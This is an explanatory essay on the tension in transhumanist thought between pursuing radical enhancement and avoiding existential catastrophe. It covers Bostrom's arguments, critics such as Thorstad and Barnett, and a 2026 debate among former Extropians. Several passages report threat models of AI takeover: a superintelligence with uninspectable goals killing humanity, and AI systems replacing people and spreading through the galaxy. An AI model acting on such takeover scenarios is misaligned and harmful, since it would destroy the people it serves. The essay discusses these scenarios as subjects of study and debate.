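# Aiming for a radically better future and surviving the transition to it: a tension in transhumanist strategy

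## The transhumanist hope and the idea of existential risk

Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, disease and fixed mental capacity. Transhumanists hope for much longer lives, greater intelligence and a level of wellbeing that present bodies and brains cannot sustain. Many of them also think that the technologies needed for this could kill everyone, or permanently limit humanity to a small part of what it could have had. They have argued since the 1990s about how to weigh the hope against the danger, and by 2026 the argument was mostly about artificial intelligence.

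### The hope, and why people now alive have a stake in it

*The Transhumanist Declaration*, a list of eight short points by twenty-two people, is the closest thing the movement has to a creed. In it, Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998) look forward to an end to ageing, involuntary suffering, the shortcomings of the human intellect and confinement to a single planet. The board of Humanity+, an organisation that promotes transhumanism, adopted a revised version in March 2009. Vita-More (1983) classes ageing as a disease in *The Transhumanist Manifesto*, which she has revised three times since. The label matters because far fewer people think it strange to want a cure for a disease than to want to escape a natural span of life.

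In *Transhumanist Values*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes human nature as a work in progress. Transhumanists hope to become "posthumans", his word for beings with vastly greater capacities than anyone has now. A posthuman in this sense need not belong to a successor species, since someone living today could become one, given enough time.

Many transhumanists expect this future within decades, soon enough that people alive today could gain from hurrying. Their main reason is superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than humans in nearly every field. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better version of itself, which could then do the same. He called this process an intelligence explosion. Superintelligence might then solve in years problems that would take human researchers centuries, including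 the biology of ageing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which placed the turning point at about 2045. Every step here is a forecast, and a person can hold the transhumanist ideal without believing any of the dates.

Those who do believe them have a personal interest in the timing of the transition from today's world to one transformed by very powerful technology. Bostrom notes that some transhumanists look after their health with this in mind. Others sign up for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope that later medicine can revive it.

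### The worry grew up in the same circle

The philosopher Max More led the Extropians. One of the group's principles was "perpetual progress", the idea that people should keep pushing back the limits on lifespan and intelligence and treat no stage as final. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), today's transhumanist futurism began on the group's mailing list. The list's most active members around 2000 included More, the designer and writer Natasha Vita-More, the researcher Anders Sandberg and a young self-taught AI theorist, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

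Much of the early thinking about human extinction came out of these networks. In April 2001 Bostrom gave a talk in Palo Alto at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation devoted to nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he then offered the institute's readers a longer version and wondered whether it might become a white paper for them. It came out the following year as a journal article, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

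Under the second half of that definition, a world that gave up advanced technology for ever would have suffered an existential catastrophe even if everyone in it lived comfortably, because Bostrom counted the chance to become posthuman as part of humanity's potential. (Extinction is only one of the four types of catastrophe he listed.) The concept therefore included the transhumanist hope from the start. Someone who does not share that hope can still fear extinction, but has less reason to see permanent technological standstill as an equal disaster.

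Bostrom did not count events from which humanity could recover as existential catastrophes, even terrible ones such as a world war with conventional weapons. He drew the line there because societies have learned to handle ordinary disasters by trial and error, which cannot work for a disaster that ends the species. He also used "risk" in a subjective sense. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Later knowledge showed that it could not have, but the test was still an existential risk given what people knew at the time.

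Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the overall probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, and added that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He rightly called this his subjective opinion, since he surveyed many scenarios and several indirect arguments but did not calculate the figure. He also said that the subject would deserve serious attention even if the probability were 1 per cent.

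Bostrom based a rule of thumb on the size of the stakes and named it Maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. Suppose one policy has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and leads to a decent future if it works, while another has an 85 per cent chance and leads to a magnificent one. Under Maxipok, the first policy is better, however magnificent the second future, so long as the decent future is not so poor that it counts as an existential disaster itself. Bostrom did not offer this as an absolute principle, since people have moral aims besides preventing existential disaster. He also distinguished it from the rule of choosing the act with the best worst case. No policy can rule out extinction entirely, so that rule would favour whichever act brings the most benefit if extinction is imminent.

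The same concern appears in the *Declaration*. Baily and colleagues warn of realistic scenarios in which humanity loses most or all of what it values, and remark that "although all progress is change, not all change is progress." In the fifth point of the 2009 wording, they call for urgent and heavy funding for several things, including the reduction of existential risks and the means to preserve life and health. They list both in one sentence without saying which should take priority if they conflict.

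### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of a halt to superintelligence research, moved further between the two concerns than anyone else in this circle. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, he says that he spent several years as an accelerationist, someone who wants to build AI as quickly as possible.

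Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, traces the attitude to his childhood reading. He saw two sides, the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards since the Dark Ages and the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination, anaesthesia in childbirth and the steam engine. Anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits sounded to him like a regulator in disguise. Even in 2008 he thought the historical record gave this suspicion some support. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping harmful medicines off the market, and causes at least 20,000 by delaying good ones. A commenter replied that the figures omit the quack remedies that nobody tries to sell because a regulator exists. The lesson is also hard to apply to extinction, which cannot be reversed the way a country can withdraw a bad drug.

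In 1997 or 1998, Yudkowsky joined an argument about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines and materials atom by atom. Fellow enthusiasts said that defence against hostile nanomachines would be easy, and some spoke of impregnable walls of diamond. He answered that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon and that attack had had the advantage over defence since 1945. He recalls in *Raised in Technophilia* that during this argument he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He had wanted to build AI at full speed because it would be wonderful. He kept that plan, but his aim was now for AI to arrive before nanotechnology.

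Bostrom made a similar case in his 2002 paper, the founding paper on existential risk, where he recommended getting superintelligence early for safety reasons. He reasoned that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could speed up the design of defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

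Yudkowsky's plan also relied on his belief that a superintelligence would be moral, which he admits in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that he had argued for in 1997. If that were true, building one faster would be no less safe. By 2001 he had accepted that someone would have to solve the problem of making an AI friendly to humans, but he still did not feel that the effort could fail. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates the change to late 2002, when he went back over his 1997 designs and worked out what they would have done. He concluded that the risk he had been willing to tolerate would have killed him. From then on he held that a builder should not proceed until he knows that it is safe to do so, and he stopped accepting the excuse that a more careless rival would otherwise get there first.

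Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that making an AI reliably friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a group that insisted on solving safety first would probably not be the first to build one, in which case its caution would change little. Yudkowsky replied that the problem is no easier because others are racing, which is compatible with Legg's point.

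A memoir written six years after the event, by a man drawing lessons from it, shows how one person reasoned, but it is not evidence about the odds of catastrophe. It does show that his beliefs about danger changed while his ideal stayed the same. Yudkowsky and Soares still write that they dream of transhumanist futures and would think it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own.

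### Where the two aims agree and where they conflict

People have to survive to enjoy longer lives or better minds, so those who want a radically better world and those who want to avoid extinction have reason to do the same things whenever the good future depends on surviving the coming decades. For example, disease surveillance, stockpiles of medicine and rehearsed quarantines lower the chance that an engineered virus ends humanity, and they also save lives in ordinary outbreaks. Bostrom thought such programmes would probably deserve a larger share of defence budgets even if one ignored existential risk.

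The aims conflict only where safety requires giving up time, money, freedom or ambition that the better future needs. Time is the clearest case. Careful preparation might make the transition perfectly smooth but delay it by eighty years. Humanity would survive and flourish, but almost everyone alive at the start would die before the transition unless cryonics worked or some separate advance extended their lives. Bostrom considered this case in 2002 and wrote that even such a smooth transition would count as an existential disaster if "desirable" means desirable for the people who are currently alive.

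He declined to settle whether it does mean that, because the answer depends on an old dispute about whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, as this debate uses the term, only effects on people who already exist matter. On the impersonal view, possible future people count too, so it is itself a loss if they never exist. Take a couple deciding whether to have a child who would very probably be happy. On the person-affecting view, nobody misses out if they decide against it, so the couple need weigh only their own wishes and those of others around them. On the impersonal view, the loss of a good life is one reason, though perhaps a weak one, to have the child.

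On the person-affecting view, the eighty-year delay would deprive nearly everyone whose interests count of what they were hoping for. On the impersonal view, eighty years is short compared with the time spanned by all the generations who will live afterwards, and a slightly better chance that those generations exist could easily justify the delay. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) claims that on many theories of value even fairly small reductions in existential risk are worth an enormous amount. He had argued earlier that safety outweighs speed because of the number of future lives at stake, and in 2026 he returned to the question from the standpoint of people now alive.

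The person-affecting view does not automatically favour haste. Extinction would kill every existing person, so someone who cares only about those people must weigh the chance of dying in a catastrophe against the near certainty of dying of old age.

The other three drawbacks create the same kind of conflict on a smaller scale. A pound spent on tracking asteroids is not available for research into ageing. A ban strict enough to stop dangerous research everywhere would need intrusive policing. A cautious generation might settle for a safe future that is much less good than the best one it could have had.

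### The Humanity+ debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 four veterans of the Extropians list, Yudkowsky, More, Sandberg and Vita-More, met online without a moderator to argue about AI. The event announcement, *AI and Human Change*, described them as longtime friends with different views. The two fullest accounts of what they said need care, because Mindplex's report is by a writer who says he belongs to the pro-AI camp, and Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is an unsigned summary.

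Yudkowsky held that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die, because developers cannot inspect how the systems they train work and so cannot know what goals a far more capable one would have. He argued that an AI could kill people without hating them, simply because it had another use for their atoms. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Bostrom, from the same circle, had already raised the use of force as a last resort in 2002, when he wrote that a coalition might have to strike a state that refused to regulate dangerous nanotechnology.

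More answered that abstaining also does harm, because everyone now living is dying of ageing and advanced AI might prevent it. His position follows from what he calls the proactionary principle, summed up in the announcement as progress guided by informed risk-taking. He framed it as a reply to the precautionary principle, the rule that innovators should hold back until they can show that a new technology is safe. More objects that this rule takes account of the harm an innovation may do but not the harm of going without it. According to Stellar Moments, he also feared that only a global authoritarian regime could enforce a halt, and he doubted that many AIs with different training would all turn against humans in the same way.

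Sandberg's view fell between theirs. He took the risks seriously but thought that several imperfect safeguards, each covering gaps in the others, might make AI safe enough, even though no one could prove it. He conceded that such layered safeguards eventually fail, and for him the practical question was whether people can add enough layers.

Vita-More preferred working with AI, and eventually merging with it, to fearing it. On the Human+ AI Project's page, she argues that Yudkowsky relies on metaphors that leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems, and that he treats a possibility as a certainty. During the debate, she said "We're not aligned" about the four of them, after observing that they were all good people who had known each other for decades.

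Making humans themselves more intelligent is one transhumanist project that may still offer common ground. Stellar Moments reports that Yudkowsky had some hope for it, since many humans start out friendly and others can check whether they have stayed so. Mindplex describes him as sceptical, but of a different proposal that included merging human brains with AI.

Stellar Moments quotes Yudkowsky as saying of the quarrel, "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences." He may be largely right about the four people present, since More would hardly favour building something he expected to kill everyone. But agreement on the odds would not end every dispute. Even if all four accepted a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe now and 5 per cent after a fifty-year wait, someone who gives full weight to future generations could accept the wait, while a seventy-year-old who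 counts only people already alive could refuse it.

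## Why safety is said to outweigh speed

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that the value of future lives favours safety over speed, even though delay means that fewer of those lives are lived. On the impersonal view, every year in which most of the universe stands empty is a year of good lives that nobody gets to live. The paper estimates the size of this loss, which at first seems to make the case for haste even stronger than it looks to a seventy-year-old who hopes to live to see the transition. Bostrom wrote mainly for utilitarians, who judge acts by the total wellbeing that results, but much of his reasoning applies to anyone who gives future lives substantial weight.

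### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ (10 trillion) stars. He used an estimate that a civilisation with very advanced technology could run 10⁴² computer operations per second on the energy of one star. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ per second. If a computer that does the same processing as a brain also has a mind, each star could support 10²⁵ minds and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each life lasts a hundred years, about 10²⁹ potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed.

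Many people doubt that a computer could have experiences. For them, Bostrom gave a second figure that counts only biological humans and assumes an average star can support ten billion of them. The loss is then over 10¹³ lives per second, more than a thousand times Earth's present population.

These lives are "lost" in the sense that the people never exist, not that anyone dies. A utilitarian who accepts the figures would still seem to have reason to drop nearly everything else and hurry. Bostrom conceded in the same paper that speed matters much more on the person-affecting view.

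### From haste to safety

Bostrom's reversal depends on the difference between postponing a good future and losing it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any policy could delay that future by only years or decades. A ten-year delay to a billion-year future wastes an enormous number of lives, but only one hundred-millionth of the total, whereas an existential catastrophe wastes all or nearly all of those lives.

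Suppose the good future would last a billion years and yield the same value in each of them. Raising the probability that it happens by one percentage point is then worth one per cent of a billion years, or ten million years, so any shorter delay is worth accepting to gain that point. More exactly, if a delay of D years raises the chance of success from p to p + 0.01, the prospects with and without the delay are equally good when (p + 0.01) × (1 billion − D) = p × 1 billion. D is ten million years if the extra point makes success certain, and nearly twenty million if the chance of success was 50 per cent to begin with. This is why Bostrom could say that a single percentage point is worth a delay of *over* ten million years.

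The number of lives per second does not affect whether safety outweighs speed, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. The ranking would be the same if minds could not run on computers, or if the supercluster's population were a million times smaller. Only the length of the future relative to the delay matters. If the good future lasted ten thousand years, one percentage point of survival probability would still be worth a century of delay. The huge populations do matter when comparing future people with those now alive, many of whom would die during a long delay.

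Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should prioritize reducing existential risk, which gave a fuller justification for the Maxipok rule he had proposed the year before. The arithmetic assumes that the future yields value at a steady rate, that a reduction in risk lasts, and that later wellbeing counts as much as earlier wellbeing. The first assumption is probably the safest. A late start does lose something, because stars burn out and distant galaxies drift out of reach. But the universe has existed for more than ten billion years, and it would be surprising if its usable resources were now shrinking by much more than one part in ten billion a year. The other two assumptions are more vulnerable, as is the underlying idea that the value of separate lives can be added together.

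### Whether lives add up

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If he was right, the billion years add nothing to the sum. *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2024) describes a case from the economist Partha Dasgupta that gives this view some appeal. Someone can either save a person who would otherwise soon die, giving them fifty more happy years, or let that person die and create a new person who would have fifty equally happy years. The totals are equal, yet many people feel a stronger reason to save the existing person.

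The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a thought experiment that supports giving weight to future people. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He saw a much bigger one between the two wars, because the second also prevents everyone who would have come later from existing. Someone can favour an existing person over a future one in a one-for-one exchange and still think it terrible if nobody ever lives again.

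Rejecting the simple sum of wellbeing is not enough to justify haste. On one alternative view, a history is better the higher the *average* wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. If later lives would be far better than past ones, safety still comes first on this view, because extinction would keep the average near its present level, while an eighty-year delay would add a few ordinary generations to a very long run of good ones. Counting each future life as a thousandth of a present one does not change the result either, since a uniform weight cancels out of the comparison between delay and risk, just as the population figures did. The argument fails at this point only under strict neutrality about future lives, or something close to it.

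However, if lives are simply added up, the eight billion people alive now barely affect a total that includes 10²³ future lives, and it is reasonable to doubt a method with that result. A defender can say that people alive now have rights that limit what anyone may do to them for the sake of a larger total. The defender could then reject some ways of increasing safety while still holding that safety is worth more than speed.

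### Whether later lives count for less

Economists routinely give later benefits less weight than earlier ones, partly because later generations will probably be richer, and an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. In the formula that economists derive from Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on saving, the discount rate is r = δ + ηg, where g is the growth rate and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its worth as people get richer. The term δ discounts wellbeing merely because it comes later, a practice Ramsey called "ethically indefensible". Only δ would weaken Bostrom's argument, because he counts lives and wellbeing, not goods.

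Even a small annual discount rate, δ, greatly weakens the case for putting safety before speed, because it compounds. At 0.1 per cent a year, an endless future counts for as much as a thousand undiscounted years, and one percentage point of safety justifies about ten years of delay. The table gives the equivalent delay for several rates, assuming success was already likely.

| Yearly discount | An endless future counts as | One percentage point is worth about |
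|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 1,000 years of delay |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 100 years of delay |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10 years of delay |
| 1% | 100 years | 1 year of delay |

Discounting people's wellbeing is troubling because, at 1 per cent a year, it implies that one death today matters as much as about 145 deaths five centuries from now, though the later victims would suffer no less.

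Beard and Kaczmarek nevertheless defend discounting future wellbeing, though they don't claim it is worth less in itself. They imagine miners trapped in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that rescuers can pass through only from A to B. Rescuers in either shaft can help the miners in B, but only those already in A can help the miners in A, so a rescuer in A should care more about the miners there. Present people are like the miners in A, because nobody can travel back from the future to help them.

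This supports some priority for the present, but much less clearly a discount rate that compounds for ever, the kind that shrinks ten million years to ten. Beard and Kaczmarek themselves conclude that a preference for present wellbeing probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk. One reason, suggested by their mineshaft example, is that nobody born later can rescue humanity from an extinction that happens this century.

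People who reject Ramsey's δ on principle have to take seriously another reason to discount future benefits, which is that humanity may die out before they arrive. The economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year in his 2006 review of climate policy, solely to allow for that chance. His figure is a guess and involves no judgement about the worth of later people, but the third row of the table still applies to it.

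### Whether later dangers undo the gain

The philosopher David Thorstad develops this worry in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He accepts for the sake of argument that future lives matter as much as present ones and that their value adds up. He then asks how much surviving this century is worth if the next one is just as dangerous.

In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. If r is 20 per cent, the expected value of the future is four centuries' worth. Halving the risk for this century alone raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points. Survival secures this century plus the expected future after it, which together are worth five centuries, so the improvement is worth half a century. If the risk were 2 per cent, halving it would add only one percentage point, but survival would secure fifty centuries'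 worth of value, so the improvement would still be worth half a century. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, so even eliminating it is worth no more than one extra century.

If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, reducing the present century's risk by one percentage point is worth about five years of civilisation at its present value, far less than Bostrom's ten million years.

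Thorstad tried several ways of restoring the larger figure. He let the value of a century grow with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times the present one. With a 20 per cent risk in every century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth was still worth less than five times the value of the present century. He also found that an action cutting risk by a tenth in every century to come would be worth five-ninths of the present century's value. In most of his models, high estimates of danger lowered the value of safety work, although campaigners usually cite such estimates to show that safety is urgent.

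One modification restored very high values, which was to assume, as the astronomer Carl Sagan had suggested, that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between gaining the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent for good, reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, is worth sixteen centuries. If the later risk is 0.01 per cent, it is worth 160. But if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the figure drops to a tenth of a century in both cases, because humanity would almost certainly not survive to reach the safe period.

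Those figures are far below ten million years, but they are enough to rank safety above speed. Sixteen centuries of delay for a two-percentage-point cut in risk works out to eight centuries per point, so a delay of a few decades would still be well worth accepting to cut risk by one point, provided it does not itself prolong the dangerous period. Bostrom's conclusion depends on danger falling fairly soon and staying low.

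Thorstad doubts that risk will undergo the huge and lasting drop that the argument requires. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has given people new powers of destruction, and future technology will be more powerful still. Thorstad thinks the hope that humanity will grow wiser is too vague to support such a drop. He takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In this model, societies spend more on safety as they get richer and eventually drive the danger towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety research can also create hazards of its own, since a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could be used to push one towards it.

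In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every remaining risk. This is a large omission here, because many transhumanists expect exactly that of a successful transition. They would say that the danger is concentrated in the transition itself and that a friendly superintelligence would deal with most later risks. They may be right, but Thorstad's models show how much depends on that belief, and anyone who relies on Bostrom's arithmetic has to defend it.

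*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), which Thorstad revised for the journal *Ethics* in 2024, examines Bostrom's own figures. In 2013 Bostrom claimed that if 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, cutting existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that this cut sounds tiny only because it refers to the chance of surviving a full billion years. To have even that small a chance, humanity would need a risk of no more than about two in a million per century, whereas many in the field believe it now faces 15 to 20 per cent. The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's 2003 figure of a single percentage point, because a one per cent chance of surviving for a billion years requires a constant risk below one in two million per century.

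Thorstad's second objection is that people who value protection against one danger forget the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had evaluated a 250-billion-dollar programme to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by one per cent. On the most favourable of their three models, it would cost between 13 cents and 5 dollars per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumed a 20 per cent risk per century from all sources and counted the programme's effect for only one century, the cost per year of life saved rose to between 250 and 1,000 dollars, compared with roughly 100 for the best global health charities. This is an argument against ranking safety above every other good cause, which is a stronger claim than ranking it above speed.

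Thorstad also questions the size of future populations. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman, no more than about thirty billion people remain to be born. That is only about four times the number now alive, so the interests of present people would no longer be negligible by comparison. However, the projection assumes that current patterns of family life continue for many centuries, and Thorstad leaves digital minds out of this part of his calculation. Those who expect the transition to end ageing or to put minds on computers will think the projection does not apply to the future they expect.

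A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's posting of *Three mistakes* protested that Thorstad's argument is not about moral mathematics, since he still multiplies probability by value and disagrees about what risks and populations will be. The commenter seems right, and this makes Thorstad's objection harder to dismiss, because a reader can accept it without giving up any moral belief.

His critics have mostly attacked the assumption of constant risk. Another commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* pointed out that 10²⁰ people should be much harder to wipe out than 10¹⁰, so the risk should fall as humanity spreads. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's 0.1 per cent is too high by at least a factor of ten. Being unsure which rate is right helps Bostrom's side more than one might expect. Humanity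 can expect to last a thousand years at Stern's rate and ten thousand at Ng's, so someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, which corresponds to a rate much nearer Ng's.

The same reply quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. If humanity gets through the present dangers and then has just a one per cent chance of lasting that long, the expected length of its future is at least ten million years, and a percentage point of safety is worth a hundred thousand years. That value falls to five years only if constant high risk is close to certain.

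Thorstad would dispute the one per cent. In *#18 David Thorstad*, he told the podcasters Pierson and Gibert that the time of perils is one of the speculative ideas that effective altruists, who try to do good on the basis of evidence, inherited from transhumanism. He said it lacks the kind of evidence he admires in their work on poverty and health. He is clearly right that such evidence is missing, but nobody has observed a civilisation either reaching safety or living under constant peril for ten thousand years, so the lack of evidence does not favour his simple model.

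### Whether anyone can predict effects so far ahead

Matthew Barnett, who wants AI development to go faster, thinks the far future should play almost no part in the decision. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) observes that experts cannot agree on what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, although they have plenty of data. He finds it incredible that anyone could know what an AI policy will do over billions of years. Someone who defends delay for the sake of the far future would have to show that it has a permanent and predictable effect, and he thinks people would be deeply sceptical of such a claim in any other field.

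In the comments on the post, Charlie Guthmann replied that predictability depends on the question. An observer five million years ago who knew that humans were coming could not have predicted the fate of chimpanzees in much detail, but might have guessed that humans would dominate and, less confidently, that chimpanzees would decline. He added, "You can't claim cluelessness on the harms and then assume the benefits are guaranteed." This objection is only partly fair to Barnett, who counts benefits within a few decades because he thinks people can forecast those better.

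Extinction is also an odd case to compare with housing policy, whose effects fade because people go on building, moving and changing the law. After an extinction, nobody is left to undo it. Barnett accepts this for an asteroid that wipes out complex life, but not for AI, because machines might carry on civilisation without humans. He also argues that preventing an AI takeover today may only postpone the loss of human control. A commenter called Denkenberger replied that the stakes remain astronomical even if eventual loss is 99 per cent likely, or even 99.9999999 per cent. The reply is good at the first figure, but the second rests the case for caution on one chance in a billion, and many people refuse to let such odds settle a decision that matters to billions of living people.

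*Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, quantifies the worry by comparing two uses of a million dollars. One produces a certain 10,000 years of healthy life. The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years and then settles other star systems, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light. Each year there is some probability of an event, such as a later extinction, that erases the second option's effect. By Thorstad's account of the results, the long-term option is better if that probability is below 0.0135 per cent a year, or about 1.3 per cent a century. When Thorstad assumed that settlers spend a thousand years developing each new world before moving on, the threshold fell to about 0.15 per cent a century. So effects can dominate the calculation without being predictable for a billion years, but they must last for many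 thousands.

Whether the future will be good is the hardest thing to predict. Guthmann notes that Bostrom's argument assumes that life descended from Earth is on balance worth having, and if it were not, preserving it for a billion years would be harmful. Beckstead (2013) draws a milder conclusion in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. He thinks Bostrom showed that humanity's long-term potential matters enormously, but not that reducing existential risk is the best way to realise it, since many other actions may also affect the far future.

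### When the ranking applies

This argument concerns choices between safety and speed, but many choices don't require trading one for the other. A telescope survey that finds dangerous asteroids makes humanity safer and delays nothing. A pause that leaves the risk unchanged loses more than 10¹³ potential lives a second, by Bostrom's own estimate, without improving safety. A pause that exposes the world to other dangers for longer could be worse for both safety and speed. In 2002, Bostrom advised developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, which was a case of recommending speed for the sake of safety.

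A one-percentage-point gain in the chance of a good future would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years, but nobody can tell from that figure whether a particular delay would produce such a gain. On Bostrom's assumptions, a ten-year pause is justified if it raises the chance by as little as one-millionth of a percentage point. Nobody can measure effects that small, and a pause that lowered the chance by a similar amount would be a mistake even if the lost time didn't matter. An advocate of delay therefore first has to show that a pause would raise the chance rather than lower it. If there is a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the pause would have to raise the chance by about a full percentage point, so the advocate would also have to show that the effect is likely to be large enough.

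Barnett would delay AI by a year to cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to cut it by one point. By Bostrom's arithmetic, the benefit of the second trade would be a million times greater than the loss from the delay. But Barnett also believes that delaying AI would not meaningfully lower the risk, and someone who believes that could accept every premise of *Astronomical Waste* and still favour speed.

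## What counts as a failed transition, and whether survival is enough

Bostrom calculates that safety should come before speed because losing a good future is so much worse than delaying one. Applying his argument requires deciding which futures count as lost. Extinction clearly counts, but worlds in which some people survive are harder to classify, and a transhumanist may judge them very differently from someone who doesn't want to live for centuries.

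### Bostrom's four types of catastrophe

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom classified existential catastrophes by how they affect humanity's progress towards "technological maturity", the stage at which productive capacity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. A mature civilisation could, for example, settle other star systems with self-copying probes, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds.

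| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches maturity. |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity. It may collapse and not recover, level off, or collapse and recover over and over. |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the possible value, and cannot put this right. It may misuse its powers from the start, or use them well for a while in a way that cannot last. |
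| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity in good order, and later events ruin its prospects for good. |

"Humanity" here means intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever body it has. Bostrom would not call it extinction if people changed themselves so much that they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, and he thinks such a change might be very desirable.

Bostrom spends little time on subsequent ruination, because people today can affect what happens after technological maturity only by helping humanity reach it in good condition. He also expects little danger at that stage, because a disaster on one planet could not destroy a civilisation that lives on many, few dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and superintelligent advisers would foresee most threats. This is the lasting fall in risk that Thorstad doubts. Bostrom gives reasons to expect it but does not estimate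 its size.

Like his 2002 definition, the list has the transhumanist hope built into it, since a civilisation that permanently refuses the technology counts as a failure.

### A safe world that never ends ageing

A peaceful and prosperous world in which people still grow old and die at about ninety could count as a failed transition on Bostrom's list, depending on why they still die.

If a world government has stopped research for good, humanity has stagnated. Bostrom suggests that constant surveillance and chemical manipulation of people's brains might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. He adds that permanently ruling out any deep change to human biology may be an existential catastrophe in itself. But if people could end ageing whenever they liked and have decided against it, they have not stagnated, because a mature civilisation only has to be able to develop a technology quickly,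 not to use it. Their world could then fail only as a flawed realisation, which is a value judgement. A utilitarian who adds up lives might see little wrong, since each death makes room for someone new, while a transhumanist who thinks the best experiences need centuries of growth would see an immense loss.

A pause that people can later lift is not a failure. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief" in this context. He also thinks a permanent standstill would be hard to maintain, since the longer it lasts, the more likely it is that something will end it. A ban is worrying because the system for enforcing it might outlast the reasons for it.

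That worry can reverse a policy judgement. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent without a worldwide ban on advanced AI and 1 per cent with one, but the ban has a 20 per cent chance of becoming permanent. Someone who counts only extinction as failure will favour the ban. On Bostrom's list, a permanent ban is also a failure because it would keep humanity from maturity, so the ban raises the chance of failure from 10 per cent to about 21 per cent. Two people who accept these forecasts and want to minimise existential risk could therefore disagree about the ban.

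Bostrom puts a contented standstill in the same class as extinction because of how many future lives both would rule out. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to about 10¹⁶ lives. If biological humans settled the part of the universe they could reach, he estimates at least 10³⁴ years of life, or roughly 10³² lives of a hundred years. The earthbound future therefore contains about one part in 10¹⁶ of the lives that were possible, which is hardly distinguishable from nothing in a simple sum of lives. One could also take this result as a reason to distrust the sum. Someone can agree with Parfit that human extinction would be far worse than a war that spares one person in a hundred, without thinking that a billion good years on Earth are worth next to nothing.

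Bostrom also compares the present world to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on its launch pad for a long time and coast in space for even longer, but in between it must keep burning fuel or crash. Saving fuel in mid-air prolongs the flight but leads to a worse outcome. The comparison is a good warning against half-measures, but it supports pressing on only if civilisation cannot settle safely at a modest level of technology, which people who favour a permanent ban dispute.

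### Thriving machines and no people

Barnett describes an AI takeover that kills everyone as a "catastrophe of replacement". AI systems capable of destroying humanity would presumably still be running afterwards, and might build their own civilisation and spread through the galaxy. Barnett regards this as an absolute disaster for the eight billion people who would die, but denies that it is an astronomical loss of the kind Bostrom described.

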